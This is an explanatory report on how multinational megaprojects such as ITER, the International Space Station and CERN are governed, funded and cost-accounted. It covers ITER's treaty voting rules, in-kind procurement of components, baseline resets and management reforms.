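# Governance and cost record of ITER, the International Space Station and other multinational megaprojects

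## What multinational megaprojects are and how their costs are counted

A multinational megaproject is a project costing roughly a billion dollars or more that several governments fund and control under a formal agreement. Governments have used such agreements to build particle accelerators, a space station, combat aircraft and an experimental fusion reactor. Most of these projects cost more than their founders said they would, and either finished late or have yet to finish. People who propose a joint AI lab, in which several governments would develop the most capable AI systems together, often take one of these projects as a model, usually CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

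The best-known cases differ in purpose and in what kind of body, if any, runs them. The European Space Agency (ESA) is a permanent agency with many programmes, but its members face the same questions.

| Project | Purpose | Members | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Experimental fusion reactor in southern France | European Union (through its atomic energy community, Euratom), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States | Treaty organisation |
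| International Space Station | Inhabited research station in orbit | United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 ESA member states | Treaty plus agreements between space agencies; no joint organisation |
| Large Hadron Collider | Particle collider near Geneva | CERN's member states, almost all European, with contributions from the United States, Japan, Russia and others | Treaty organisation (CERN) |
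| European Spallation Source | Neutron source for materials research in Lund, Sweden | Sweden and Denmark as hosts, with other European states | Research consortium under EU law |
| FAIR | Ion and antiproton accelerator in Darmstadt, Germany | Germany as host, with other European states, India and Russia among the founders | Company under German law |
| European Space Agency | Joint European space programmes | European states | Treaty organisation |
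| Eurofighter | Combat aircraft | Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom | Agreement between governments, with a joint procurement agency |
| A400M | Military transport aircraft | Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey, United Kingdom | Agreement between governments, with a joint procurement agency |
| F-35 | Combat aircraft | United States, with Australia, Canada, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom | Lead-nation programme |

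### What governments want from sharing

The most obvious reason for countries to build a megaproject together is to share the cost. ITER's host, the European Union, pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six members split the rest equally, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). That comes to about 9% each. The ITER Agreement, which the EU published together with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), obliges the members to share what they learn on equal terms. This is a good bargain for the smaller contributors, at least while the cost stays near what they agreed to.

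Expertise matters too. The tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic vessel at the center of ITER, is a Soviet invention that first ran in 1958, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), and by the time of the treaty Europe, Japan and the United States had spent decades working on their own machines.

The diplomatic value of these projects is harder to price. The space station treaty, published by Justice Canada, and the ITER treaty both use the phrase "genuine partnership", and both include the United States and Russia as partners. A government may value such a partnership for its own sake and accept a more expensive machine to get it, in which case judging the machine on cost alone leaves out part of what the money bought.

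Governments also expect something in return for their contributions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress set conditions when it authorised membership of ITER in 2005. The American share of high-technology components had to be at least proportionate to the American payment. American researchers had to have full access to the data and an equitable share of the experiments. The United States had to have a role in all collective decisions and would owe nothing for cost overruns in components that other members made.

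Each of these is a reasonable thing for a legislature to want. When all seven members want them, however, the machine has to be divided so that each member's industry gets an interesting part, little can change without everyone's agreement, and there is no common fund to rescue a late component. ITER's Director-General, Barabaschi (2026), in *ITER*, lists organisational complexity and political compromises first among the drivers of the reactor's cost. His list also includes technical complexity, growing requirements and the difficulties of first-of-a-kind parts. His advice for building faster and at lower cost includes avoiding "problematic sharing of deliveries". He is not neutral, since he runs the organisation that those compromises produced.

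### Four legal forms

The legal form settles who can sign a contract, who employs the staff and who is liable when the money runs out.

A treaty organisation, such as ITER, is a legal person that states create by treaty. ITER can make contracts, own property, obtain licences and go to court in the territory of every member. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and membership does not make a government liable for the organisation's obligations. Unusually, ITER must obey French rules on nuclear safety and licensing. The ITER Organization's *Status of Organization* notes that French law therefore treats ITER as a nuclear operator.

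Under an agreement between agencies, each national agency keeps its own budget, staff and contractors, and the agencies promise one another hardware and services. The space station works this way under a treaty that ministers and officials signed in Washington on 29 January 1998 (ESA 1998). ESA describes three levels in the legal framework: the treaty between fifteen governments, four memoranda between NASA and the partner agencies, and more detailed arrangements below them. The station has no central organisation with its own budget, so any overrun falls in the accounts of the individual agencies. Eurofighter and A400M use a variant in which the governments agree on what they want and a joint procurement agency signs the contracts with industry for all of them.

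FAIR chose to be a company owned by states. Governments or their research institutes hold the shares, and national law governs the accounts, the directors and any insolvency. Suppliers and banks know how to deal with such a company. But shareholders do not ordinarily have to contribute more than they promised, which gives a reluctant government strong bargaining power when costs rise. The European Spallation Source has a legal form between a company and a treaty organisation. EU law provides this form for shared research facilities, so the founders did not need to write their own treaty.

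In a lead-nation programme, one government runs the project with its own officials and under its own procurement law, and other countries join on the terms it offers. The F-35 is the standard example. The forms mix in practice. The International Space Station, for instance, is described as a partnership but also has a lead partner.

### Cash, components and the baseline

Members of a multinational project can pay cash into its common budget or contribute in kind by providing components, services or seconded staff. The ITER Agreement provides for both, and each member delivers its components through a domestic agency, the national or European body that buys them from industry. Through fiscal year 2017, the United States had contributed much more to ITER in kind (about $975 million) than in cash ($145 million), according to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE’s cost estimate of fusion project*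 (2018).

Partners in a multinational megaproject usually agree on the credited value of a component, such as a magnet, before anyone builds it. The member that supplies it receives that credit even if the component costs half or twice as much. ITER records these credits in its own notional currency, the ITER unit of account. The member records the actual cost in its own accounts, in its own currency and under its own accounting rules.

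A project's baseline is the approved cost and schedule against which managers and governments measure later performance. An overrun is the amount by which the actual or newly estimated cost exceeds a stated earlier estimate, when both use the same prices and cover the same scope. Public arguments about megaprojects often ignore differences in prices and scope.

In April 2018, US energy undersecretary Paul Dabbar told a Senate subcommittee that ITER would cost $65 billion to build, while ITER's headquarters stood by its figure of $22 billion. Different accounting methods could produce this gap without anyone lying. According to Physics Today, the Department of Energy took the top of its range for the American contribution, $6.4 billion, and scaled it up to the whole project. But the department adds a contingency (money held back for problems that nobody has yet identified) of nearly 50%, while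 South Korea, China and Japan add none. Procurement in China, India, Russia and South Korea also cost 15 to 20% less than in Europe, according to ITER. Scaling up from the European contribution, which includes a 10% contingency, gives €25.6 billion. The $65 billion figure was a poor estimate of ITER's worldwide cost because it applied American prices and contingency to other members' work. The $6.4 billion figure was still a fair warning to American taxpayers about their own share.

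Differences in what a cost figure covers cause as much confusion. In 2016, an external review confirmed an extra €4.6 billion in costs for ITER's central organisation. The figure excluded the members' components, which make up more than 80% of the total cost (Kramer, 2016, *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*), so it does not measure cost growth for the whole project.

That year's estimates of the American share also differed, and about two thirds of the gap came from their different end dates. The Department of Energy expected to pay $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, while ITER's own total implied at most $2.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now*. The department's figure ran to 2035, and ITER's ran only to the first plasma in 2025. The department's cost to that earlier date was $3.2 billion.

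### An invented telescope, 40% or 150% over budget

Suppose that several countries sign a treaty in 2010 to build a large telescope, with a first estimate of €2.0 billion. In 2014, after the engineers finish the design, the governing council approves a baseline of €2.5 billion in 2010 prices, made up of €1.0 billion in cash and €1.5 billion in in-kind parts at credited value. By the time the telescope opens in 2025, spending from the common budget has reached €2.0 billion in 2010 prices, double the plan. The in-kind parts are still counted at €1.5 billion, because their credited value does not change. The joint accounts therefore show €3.5 billion against the baseline of €2.5 billion, an overrun of 40%.

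Each row of the table changes one more thing and keeps the changes above it.

| Method of counting | Final cost | Earlier estimate | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the 2014 baseline, in-kind parts at credited value | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion | 40% |
| Against the first estimate of 2010 | €3.5 billion | €2.0 billion | 75% |
| In-kind parts at the €1.7 billion that members really spent | €3.7 billion | €2.0 billion | 85% |
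| One member's $520 million of parts converted at $1.04 to the euro (the 2025 rate) instead of $1.30 (the 2010 rate) | €3.8 billion | €2.0 billion | 90% |
| With an instrument hall that the council added later for €0.2 billion | €4.0 billion | €2.0 billion | 100% |
| Final cost in 2025 prices, which are 25% higher | €5.0 billion | €2.0 billion | 150% |

Every row describes the same telescope, but the overrun depends on the starting estimate. A project manager whose job began with the 2014 baseline would report 40%, while a newspaper comparing the final cost with the 2010 announcement would report 150%.

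The newspaper's figure does break the definition of an overrun, twice. Put the first estimate into 2025 prices as well and it becomes €2.5 billion, so the overrun falls to 100%. Take out the added hall and it falls to 90%. That still leaves a range from 40% to 90% for people who follow the definition faithfully, and most of that range comes from the choice of starting estimate. (How much each step seems to matter depends on the order. Had the starting estimate changed last, it would have moved the result from 100% to 150%.)

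In-kind contributions can hide overruns, even though their row looks small here. If a project took every contribution in kind, at credited value, its joint accounts could never show an overrun, however much its members spent.

### Two performance indices, and how a new baseline resets them

Nobody wants to wait until a project ends to learn how it is doing. Managers therefore use earned value management, a method that compares the work done so far with the plan and with the money spent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets out the two main ratios in GAO's *Analyze Performance*:

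- Schedule performance index = budgeted value of the work done ÷ budgeted value of the work planned to date
- Cost performance index = budgeted value of the work done ÷ money spent on it

A value above 1 is good for both indices. Suppose that by 2019 the telescope team was due to have finished €1.5 billion of work, but had finished work valued at €1.2 billion in the baseline and spent €1.6 billion, counting in-kind parts at their credited value throughout. The schedule index is then 0.80 and the cost index 0.75. Work worth €1.3 billion remains, but only €0.9 billion of the budget is left. To finish within the baseline, the team would have to complete €1.44 of planned work for every euro it spends, compared with €0.75 so far. GAO's rule of thumb is that an estimate is too optimistic if the required rate exceeds the achieved rate by more than five percentage points, and here the gap is 69 points.

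The schedule index also fails to show delay once a project is finished, because the work done then equals the work planned. A project that finishes ten years late still ends with a schedule index of exactly 1. The cost index continues to reflect overspending unless later work comes in under budget, which GAO considers highly unlikely.

The telescope's council abandons the old plan and approves a new budget of €3.5 billion, which covers the €1.6 billion already spent and €1.9 billion for the remaining work. In the most common kind of reset, according to GAO's *Key Steps of the Overtarget Budget-Overtarget Schedule Process*, managers set the planned value and the completed value equal to the money already spent. All three values are now €1.6 billion, so the cost and schedule indices both return to 1.00 without any additional work being done.

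Work done after the reset also earns more credit. A task previously valued at €130 million now counts as €190 million. If the team completes it for €180 million, its cost index is 1.06. Under the old baseline, the index would have been 0.72, slightly worse than the record that led to the reset.

A new baseline can be legitimate. GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* supports a reset when the old variances are so large that they hide new problems managers could still fix. Managers can keep the old variances on the books after a reset, though they usually do not. The danger is in resetting repeatedly, and GAO's example is the Airborne Laser, an American missile-defence weapon whose main contract went through several new baselines while its cost rose from about $1 billion in 1996 to about $2 billion in 2003. Under GAO's rules, a reset may not change the record of money actually spent, so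 that is the figure to follow across baselines.

ITER is in this position now. Its schedule and cost indices were both above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). Barabaschi gave them as 1.03 for schedule and 1.15 for cost, counted from January 2024, though slides by Becoulet put the schedule index for 2024 alone slightly lower, at 0.99. The indices measure performance against Baseline 2024, which replaced a 2016 plan that the chair of ITER's Council called "no longer workable" in the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*. Two years of keeping to the plan is evidence of better management, but the indices exclude the slippage before 2024. It is also unclear how much of the project the cost index covers, because in 2018 the members did not report the real cost of their components to the ITER Organization. If they still do not,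 the index excludes most of what their governments are spending.

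## Agreeing on a treaty, a site and voting rules: ITER

ITER took 21 years to get from a summit statement to a signed treaty. The compromises its founders made in that time still affect how the project picks its leaders and how it can raise its budget.

### From a summit to a design

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. Their joint statement covered a long list of topics, from nuclear war to televised sport, and ended with a call for wide international cooperation on fusion energy, according to ITER's *Third of the way there* (2025). Fusion suited both leaders as a gesture because the two countries had about the same knowledge of it, as GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) points out, so neither had to fear giving away more than it received.

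Teams from an older joint project, INTOR, met in Vienna two to four times a year but never produced a design. ITER absorbed INTOR in 1987 and had a proper design team, which Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States supported under the auspices of the International Atomic Energy Agency. When the United States left in the late 1990s, the others shrank the machine and cut its estimated cost to about $5 billion. They published the final design in 2001, and the United States rejoined in 2003.

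### Two sites and one reactor

Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia began formal talks on building the reactor in November 2001, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). China, the United States and South Korea joined in 2003, and Canada dropped out that December. By then the two candidate sites were Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in Japan. Ministers met in Washington the same month but could not choose between them. In the ITER parties' *Joint Communique*, they said both sites were so excellent that they needed further evaluation, and they planned to meet again in February. They did not agree on a site until June 2005.

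The parties had agreed to decide by consensus, so no majority could impose a site on either contender. Japan and the European Union resolved the dispute by first settling what the loser would receive. Agence Europe's *Japanese and Europeans move forward toward agreement* (2005) reports that Japan made a written proposal in September 2004, the EU offered its own version in November, and the two reached agreement in Geneva on 5 May 2005. The text of their deal, published as the ITER parties' *Joint Paper* (2005), refers only to a "Host" and a "non-Host". The EU became the Host and Japan the non-Host on 28 June, when ministers meeting in Moscow chose Cadarache in the ITER parties' *Joint Declaration by the Representatives of the Parties to the ITER Negotiations* (2005).

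This is a sensible way to bargain, because as long as either side might lose, both have a reason to make the compensation for the loser fair. By May 2005, though, the delegates may well have known who would win, in which case the neutral wording was mostly a way to save face.

In return for giving up the reactor, Japan received:

- **Components.** The EU agreed to buy parts worth 10% of all ITER components from Japanese industry, out of its own contribution. Japan could therefore supply 20% of the components while paying 10% of the cost. The credited value of the extra work was about $302 million in 1989 prices.
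- **Staff.** Japan got 20% of the posts in the ITER Organization, twice its share of the cost. The EU took 40% instead of 50%.
- **The top job.** The EU promised to support a suitable Japanese candidate for Director-General.
- **Council meetings and votes.** A significant number of Council meetings would take place in Japan, and the EU accepted voting weights that would keep it from dominating.
- **The Broader Approach.** The EU and Japan would each put €339 million into other fusion research in Japan. The candidates included a smaller tokamak, a simulation centre and a centre for running experiments remotely.
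- **The next reactor.** If countries jointly build a demonstration power plant after ITER, the EU will support Japan's bid to host it.

The financial terms of the deal were not unreasonable for ending an 18-month stand-off over a $5 billion machine, but its terms on personnel look worse. The promise on the Director-General tied the project's most important appointment to a nationality before anyone knew who would be available. In November 2005 the negotiators unanimously accepted Japan's nominee, Kaname Ikeda, then its ambassador to Croatia, according to the ITER parties' *Fifth Preparatory Meeting* (2005). The members later extended Japan's privilege, and a second Japanese Director-General, Osamu Motojima, took over in 2010.

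India joined at the ITER parties' *Twelfth ITER Negotiation Meeting* in December 2005. The host was due to pay 50% and each other party 10%, so adding a seventh party raised the total from 100% to 110%. The parties therefore scaled the shares down to five elevenths for Euratom, the host, and one eleventh for each of the others. In effect, they kept the surplus 10% as a reserve, which they would pay only if the Director-General asked for it and the whole Council agreed. ITER, a machine that nobody had built before, therefore began with a 10% contingency that any member could block.

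The negotiators finished the ITER treaty text in Tokyo on 1 April 2006. The seven parties signed it in Paris on 21 November, 21 years to the day after the Geneva summit ended.

### What needs unanimity and what does not

The treaty makes the ITER Council the governing body, and each member sends up to four representatives. The Council meets twice a year unless it decides otherwise, usually in June and November. The Director-General runs the organisation for a five-year term, which the Council may extend once. Members may not instruct the staff, but they influence who is appointed, because appointments must reflect each member's contribution as well as the candidates' qualifications.

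Article 6(8) lists the Council decisions that require unanimity. For all other decisions, Article 6(9) requires members to seek consensus first and to vote if that fails. The table follows the text of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) as published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

| Decision | Agreement needed |
|---|---|
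| Appointing, replacing or extending the Director-General | Unanimity |
| Main management structure and number of staff | Unanimity |
| Total budget for each phase, and the range for yearly adjustments | Unanimity |
| Changing the members' cost shares | Unanimity |
| Admitting a new member | Unanimity |
| Annual budget, yearly update of the plan, senior appointments | Consensus, or else a weighted vote |
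| Moving a component from one member to another, with cost shares unchanged | Consent of the members concerned, plus consensus or a weighted vote |
| Safety, licensing and environmental matters | Consensus or a weighted vote, plus the host's agreement |
| Amending the treaty | Unanimity in the Council, then ratification by every member |

Under the treaty, the Council's rules of procedure set the voting weights. In the draft rules that the negotiators attached to their final report, Euratom has three votes during construction and the other six members have one each. A proposal needs six of the nine votes. Euratom can therefore pass a proposal with any three partners and block one with a single ally, but the other six can outvote it if they all unite. It pays 45% of the cost and has a third of the votes, which is what the EU had promised Japan. During operation the weights would be closer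 to the cost shares, with six votes for Euratom, three each for Japan and the United States, and two each for the rest. A proposal would then need eleven votes from at least four members.

There is a good case for requiring unanimity on the total budget. Parliaments do not let other countries decide how much they spend. An outvoted member could refuse to pay, and if it were also the only maker of a particular magnet, the majority would have gained very little. The drawback is that any member can hold up the budget to get something else it wants. The case for unanimity on the management structure is much weaker, because it is hard to see what vital national interest depends on seven governments agreeing on the number of departments in an engineering organisation.

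### One cost increase, step by step

Suppose the Director-General learns in January that assembling the machine will cost €550 million more than planned.

The ITER Organization is responsible for assembly, so this cost has to come from the common budget. An increase in the cost of a component would normally fall on the member that makes it, without a Council vote. If a design change caused the increase, the member can ask the Council for a remedy, but it has to prove the effect on its costs.

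The Director-General then checks whether the increase fits within the range the Council has already allowed for yearly adjustments. If it does, it can go into the annual budget with six of nine votes. If it does not, the total budget has to rise, which all seven members must approve. Euratom's share of the increase is €250 million, and each of the other six members' is €50 million.

Under the draft rules, the item must reach the chair 30 days before the meeting and the documents must go out 21 days before. The proposal easily meets both deadlines for the June meeting. Six members agree. The seventh does not object to the proposal, but its finance ministry has not yet approved the €50 million. The increase therefore fails, even though the six members in favour pay ten elevenths of the cost and hold eight of the nine votes.

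The next ordinary meeting is in November. The chair could call an extraordinary meeting sooner or ask for a decision in writing, but for questions that require unanimity, every member has to write back and agree. In November the seventh member agrees, and the first instalment can enter the following year's budget. The legislatures still have to provide the money. In 2014 Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the US Department of Energy, threatened to delete the whole $150 million the administration had requested for ITER, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014).

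A year has passed, and nobody has behaved unreasonably. If the Director-General had tried to save money by moving a component to a cheaper country, the member losing the work would also have had to consent.

The Council treats real increases more cautiously. When a later Director-General proposed a new schedule and cost, the Council first commissioned an independent review, then considered the result at an extraordinary meeting in April 2016, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Accepts Report of Independent Review Group* (2016).

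### The assessment of 2013

The treaty requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor of ITER's management every two years. The assessor has full access to staff and records, and reports only to the Council. For the third assessment the Council chose the firm of William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He worked with Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former US deputy energy secretary, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

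The reviewers wrote that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control" and that its leadership was weak and lacked a sense of urgency. Claessens (2020), in *How to Manage Such a Complex Program*, quotes their finding that the organisation's academic culture led to long debates and to key decisions for which nobody took responsibility. They also called its decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented". IFPiLM's *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* repeats that phrase and describes endless exchanges between headquarters, members and suppliers over each modification. Work on the reactor's foundations had stopped in June 2013 after disputes over the design, and it did not resume for eight months.

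Relations with the domestic agencies were bad. Science (2014) reported that agencies in conflict with headquarters sometimes bypassed it and applied pressure through their country's delegates on the Council. The treaty makes this an obvious tactic, because the Director-General is supposed to manage the agencies' deliveries but answers to the governments behind those agencies.

The assessors also found that the Council acted only when everyone agreed, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The treaty allows the Council to vote on annual budgets, senior appointments and many other matters, so a large part of the paralysis was habit. People who had worked closely with ITER officials said Motojima also insisted on consensus inside the organisation.

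The assessors made 11 recommendations. Among other things, they wanted the Council to speed up the change to a new Director-General, reduce the number of senior managers, simplify the bureaucracy and produce a realistic schedule. They also wanted stronger systems engineering (the work of making the parts fit together) and a proper nuclear safety culture. They wanted headquarters staff to regard the domestic agencies' success as their own, and they told the Council to start acting like a board of directors.

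The Council received the report in November 2013, as ITER (2013) announced, and restricted the full text to a few senior managers and Council members. Robert Iotti, the American who chaired the Council from January 2014, explained that outsiders might have taken it to mean that the project was a major failure. The New Yorker obtained and published the executive summary anyway. Such secrecy is a bad sign in a publicly funded project, because legislators who cannot read the assessment have to guess how serious the problems are and may well overestimate them.

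All three assessors were Americans, and the United States had threatened more than once to pull its funding, so the assessment may have been biased. But an Indian team had raised many of the same issues in 2011, and in February 2014 the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to ITER (2014). It is harder to say how much Motojima was to blame. Iotti said that some of the obstacles were outside Motojima's control, and that the members had built in inefficiencies "with the full consent of the parties". Motojima said that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the most qualified people regardless of nationality. Iotti thought that he could have, but had not always been willing to resist the political pressure.

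### What Bernard Bigot could change

The reforms began before the new Director-General arrived. In May 2014, officials from headquarters and the domestic agencies agreed on how to work together better. That October, discussions in a Council advisory committee led the Council to order a reliable schedule, according to GAO.

Bernard Bigot, a former head of the French atomic energy commission, took over in March 2015. The Council had stopped treating the job as Japan's, which ended that part of the site bargain after about nine years. Bigot hired a new senior management team and tied the work of headquarters more closely to that of the domestic agencies. He also set up project teams for the two items that worried him most, the vacuum vessel and the buildings. A Korean who had worked on South Korea's own tokamak led the vessel team, and someone from the European domestic agency led the buildings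 team, according to minutes of the US government's fusion advisory committee, FESAC (2016). South Korea and Europe were each making part of the vessel, so it helped to have one person in charge of all of it.

None of this required a treaty amendment, which every member would have had to ratify. Appointing a new Director-General and changing the management structure both require a unanimous Council vote, and the Council agreed to both once its members were alarmed enough. Bigot arrived about four years after the Indian team's review. The seven domestic agencies remained, as did the vetoes over money and each member's right to keep its own components.

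The US Department of Energy praised the improvements in a May 2016 report, according to Physics Today, but AIP reported that the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, recommended staying in ITER only through fiscal year 2018 and then reassessing. He was right to be careful, since the members later had to abandon the schedule they adopted in 2016. According to Claessens, another drawback of the new style was that Bigot liked to dismiss people with immediate effect, and the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled against ITER in several cases.

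### CERN's Council can outvote its members

The CERN Convention, the laboratory's founding treaty, gives each member state one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority. Approving the budget requires two thirds of the members voting, appointing a Director-General requires two thirds of all members, and admitting a new member state requires unanimity. In practice the delegates seek as much agreement as they can, but a government that wants to hold out knows the others can go ahead without it.

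Under such rules, the €550 million increase would have passed in June by six votes to one. But a two-thirds majority of ITER's seven members is five votes, so five members that together pay 45% of the cost could order the EU to pay €250 million more. The EU would be very unlikely to have signed a treaty that allowed this. Equal votes work at CERN partly because no member pays close to half of the budget.

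Its members are also more alike. Bigot pointed out in Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* that they are all European and follow the same standards, while ITER has to agree on standards with suppliers in South Korea, India and China. Still, ITER's founders could have allowed six of the seven members to approve a budget increase, as long as Euratom was one of the six. Euratom, as host, would have kept its veto, and no other member could have blocked an increase alone.

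## Dividing the machine among the members: ITER's in-kind procurement

The negotiators who finished ITER's treaty text in 2006 also divided the reactor into about 90 packages and assigned most of them to particular members. This division determined who would build each part and who would pay if it cost more than expected.

The team that had designed the reactor also estimated the value of its parts. Construction came to 3,577.7 kIUA (thousand ITER units of account), according to the European Commission. Europe owed 1,626 kIUA of this and each of the other members 325. *The European Contribution to ITER* (Le Den, Adamsen and colleagues, 2018) gives the ITER Council's exchange rate for 2008 as €1,498 per unit, or about €5.4 billion for the whole machine. ITER needed a notional currency because the same part costs very different amounts in different countries, and because wages and exchange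 rates would change over a decade of construction.

### From allocation to credit

The 2006 table gave the United States 16% of the diagnostics, the instruments that measure the plasma. The ITER Organization and a domestic agency settle a component's specifications, schedule and credited value in a later agreement called a procurement arrangement. *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) sets out the terms for two American instruments, one that uses lasers and one that detects microwaves from the plasma. It also covers a port plug, the block that holds such instruments in an opening of the reactor vessel. The credited value is 4.46 kIUA, or about €6.7 million at the 2008 rate.

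Once both sides have signed an arrangement, the agency normally runs the tender and signs a contract with a supplier. Headquarters helps evaluate the bids and monitors the work, but it is not the supplier's customer, or really the agency's. In the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*, a project coordinator describes headquarters and the agency as partners "without a typical client/supplier relationship".

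The agency earns its credit in instalments. When the work reaches a milestone, the agency submits evidence to headquarters, which has 45 days to approve or refuse the credit. If headquarters does not respond in that time, the credit is approved. If it refuses, the agency has 30 days to submit a recovery plan.

The agency bears the risk of loss or damage until the parts reach the site. Inspectors check them on arrival, and more tests follow before and after installation. If a manufacturing fault appears later, the agency must repair or replace the part, but only for two years after acceptance or until first plasma, whichever comes sooner. The guarantee on a part that ITER accepted on these terms in 2026 would expire six years before the research programme is due to start in 2034.

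The American port plug also has to hold a European camera system, so the Americans must design around equipment they do not control. Their arrangement mentions other agencies' work for information only.

### Who pays when a component costs more

Because the credit is fixed in advance, a member bears any cost above it and keeps any saving. A member that cannot deliver a component must pay what it costs the ITER Organization to buy it instead, including administrative costs.

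A member's costs can far exceed its credit, as in Europe's case. Europe's 1,626 kIUA were worth about €2.4 billion in 2008. *The 2015 Edition of the Resource Estimates Plan* (2015), by the European domestic agency Fusion for Energy, put the agency's ITER construction spending up to 2020 at €5.8 billion in 2008 prices. The figures are not exactly comparable because the larger one includes support for the site, but it also leaves out the substantial additional money Europe expected to need after 2020.

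Making each member pay the full cost of its own overruns gives its government a strong reason to prevent them. Under a common budget, Korea would pay only 9% of an overrun in a Korean factory.

This argument fails when headquarters causes the extra cost. The ITER Organization writes the specifications for every component but is not responsible for the budgets that pay for them, as Fusion for Energy complained in its *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Engineers at headquarters could therefore ask for a better part without finding the money for it. An agency could refuse, because amending a procurement arrangement requires both parties to sign. The negotiators had agreed in 2006 that headquarters would value each change in units of account, and that either the effects would balance out within each member's contribution or the Council would agree on some other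 compensation. But an agency could not use extra credit to pay its suppliers.

An agency could contest a design change, or accept it and absorb the cost. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, absorbed the cost of many changes to the buildings. It began constructing the main reactor building with design data for only one of the eight floors. Headquarters was due to send the rest on agreed dates, but it missed them and kept requesting changes. Some of the agency's work fell as much as 45 months behind, and the buildings were among the worst affected. Fusion for Energy had an interest in blaming headquarters, but the independent assessors of 2013 also found that weak systems engineering at headquarters had slowed the designs.

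Bernard Bigot's 2015 reforms included a Reserve Fund, financed through the members' cash contributions, to compensate the domestic agencies for changes that headquarters makes. ITER Organization's *2015 ITER Financial Report* describes the fund as under the Director-General's control. A new Executive Project Board, on which he sits with the heads of the domestic agencies, decides on the allocations.

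Suppose headquarters changes a Korean component and the change adds €11 million to its cost. Before 2015, Korea would have had to pay all of it, refuse the change or take the matter to the Council. With the fund, Europe pays €5 million and each of the other six members, including Korea, pays €1 million, so Korea has little reason to refuse. The Director-General now has to pay for changes out of a limited fund and so has a reason to request fewer of them.

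This was a good reform, but it came roughly eight years after the first procurement arrangements. The 10% reserve in the original cost-sharing deal might have served the same purpose if the Council had not needed unanimity to release it. The fund also does not address ordinary overruns. Bigot also used a cheaper remedy for the buildings. In June 2015 he blocked all further changes that would affect their design, and within six months Fusion for Energy had finished the design of three floors and approved that of a fourth.

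### The magnets

Six of ITER's seven members, all but India, made parts of its superconducting magnets. The toroidal field coils stand upright around the vessel and confine the plasma. The poloidal field coils are horizontal rings that shape the plasma, and the central solenoid, a stack of coils in the middle, drives a current through it. The table follows Barabaschi's account in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*.

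| Part | Quantity | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Niobium-tin strand, for the toroidal coils and the solenoid | Almost 700 tonnes | Nine suppliers for China, Europe, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States |
| Toroidal field coils | 18 and a spare | Europe 10, Japan 9 |
| Poloidal field coils | 6 | Europe 4, Russia 1, China 1 (on order from Europe) |
| Central solenoid | 6 modules and a spare | United States |
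| Correction coils | 18 | China |

Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes of niobium-tin strand a year. At that rate, ITER's order would have taken 47 years to fill. The nine suppliers filled it in about eight, with production peaking at 100 tonnes a year. A government building ITER alone would also have had to expand production greatly, and would probably have wanted several suppliers.

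In 2006 the negotiators divided the conductor for ITER's toroidal coils among six members. Japan received 25%, while Europe, Russia and Korea received 20% each, the United States 8% and China 7%. All six then had to ship their conductor to winding lines in Europe and Japan. Shares as small as 7% are hard to justify as engineering, but they make more sense if each government wanted its own superconductor industry.

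The coils came from several production lines. Europe used three groups of companies, each responsible for a different phase, while Japan had two suppliers that each managed the whole process. A single buyer could have saved on tooling by using one line for all 19 coils, but production would have taken longer, and a serious failure on that line would have stopped the project.

Europe made four of the poloidal coils in a purpose-built factory at the ITER site, because the largest are 24 metres across and cannot be moved on public roads. It ordered a fifth from China. A member therefore does not have to spend its contribution at home, though most governments will want to.

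The United States gave the solenoid to a single supplier. Becoulet (2025) reports in *The ITER project progress* that one module was still damaged during testing and will serve as the spare after its repair. The members finished the last of the magnets in 2025, about 17 years after work on the conductor began.

### The vacuum vessel and its thermal shield

The vacuum vessel is the double-walled steel chamber that will contain the plasma. Manufacturers build it in nine sectors, which workers in France will weld into a ring weighing about 5,200 tonnes. The 2006 table gave Europe 80% of the main vessel and Korea 20%. Europe started with seven sectors and Korea with two, but Korea later took over two of Europe's, so members could transfer work when both agreed.

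Fusion for Energy had expected to have the final design by the time it signed its manufacturing contract in late 2010. Headquarters did not supply most of it until mid-2012 and was still making changes in 2013.

In May 2022 workers lowered the first sector module, a vessel sector with its thermal shield panels and two toroidal coils, into the assembly pit. Earlier checks had found that the sector edges to be welded deviated from the specified shape. Engineers reassessed the problem and concluded that welding the sectors together in place would be too difficult.

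To repair an edge, welders built it up with metal, mostly by hand. Technicians then milled it to shape with portable machines that the project had developed for the purpose. The surface had to be accurate enough to weld and then inspect. By mid-2025 they had finished four sectors and were working on two more.

The 2006 table assigned the entire thermal shield to Korea. The shield consists of panels with cooling pipes that stop heat from reaching the very cold magnets. An inspection on delivery found three leaks in one section. Engineers traced them to stress corrosion cracking, caused here by chloride attacking steel under tension. Removing the cracks was impractical, so they decided to replace all the pipes.

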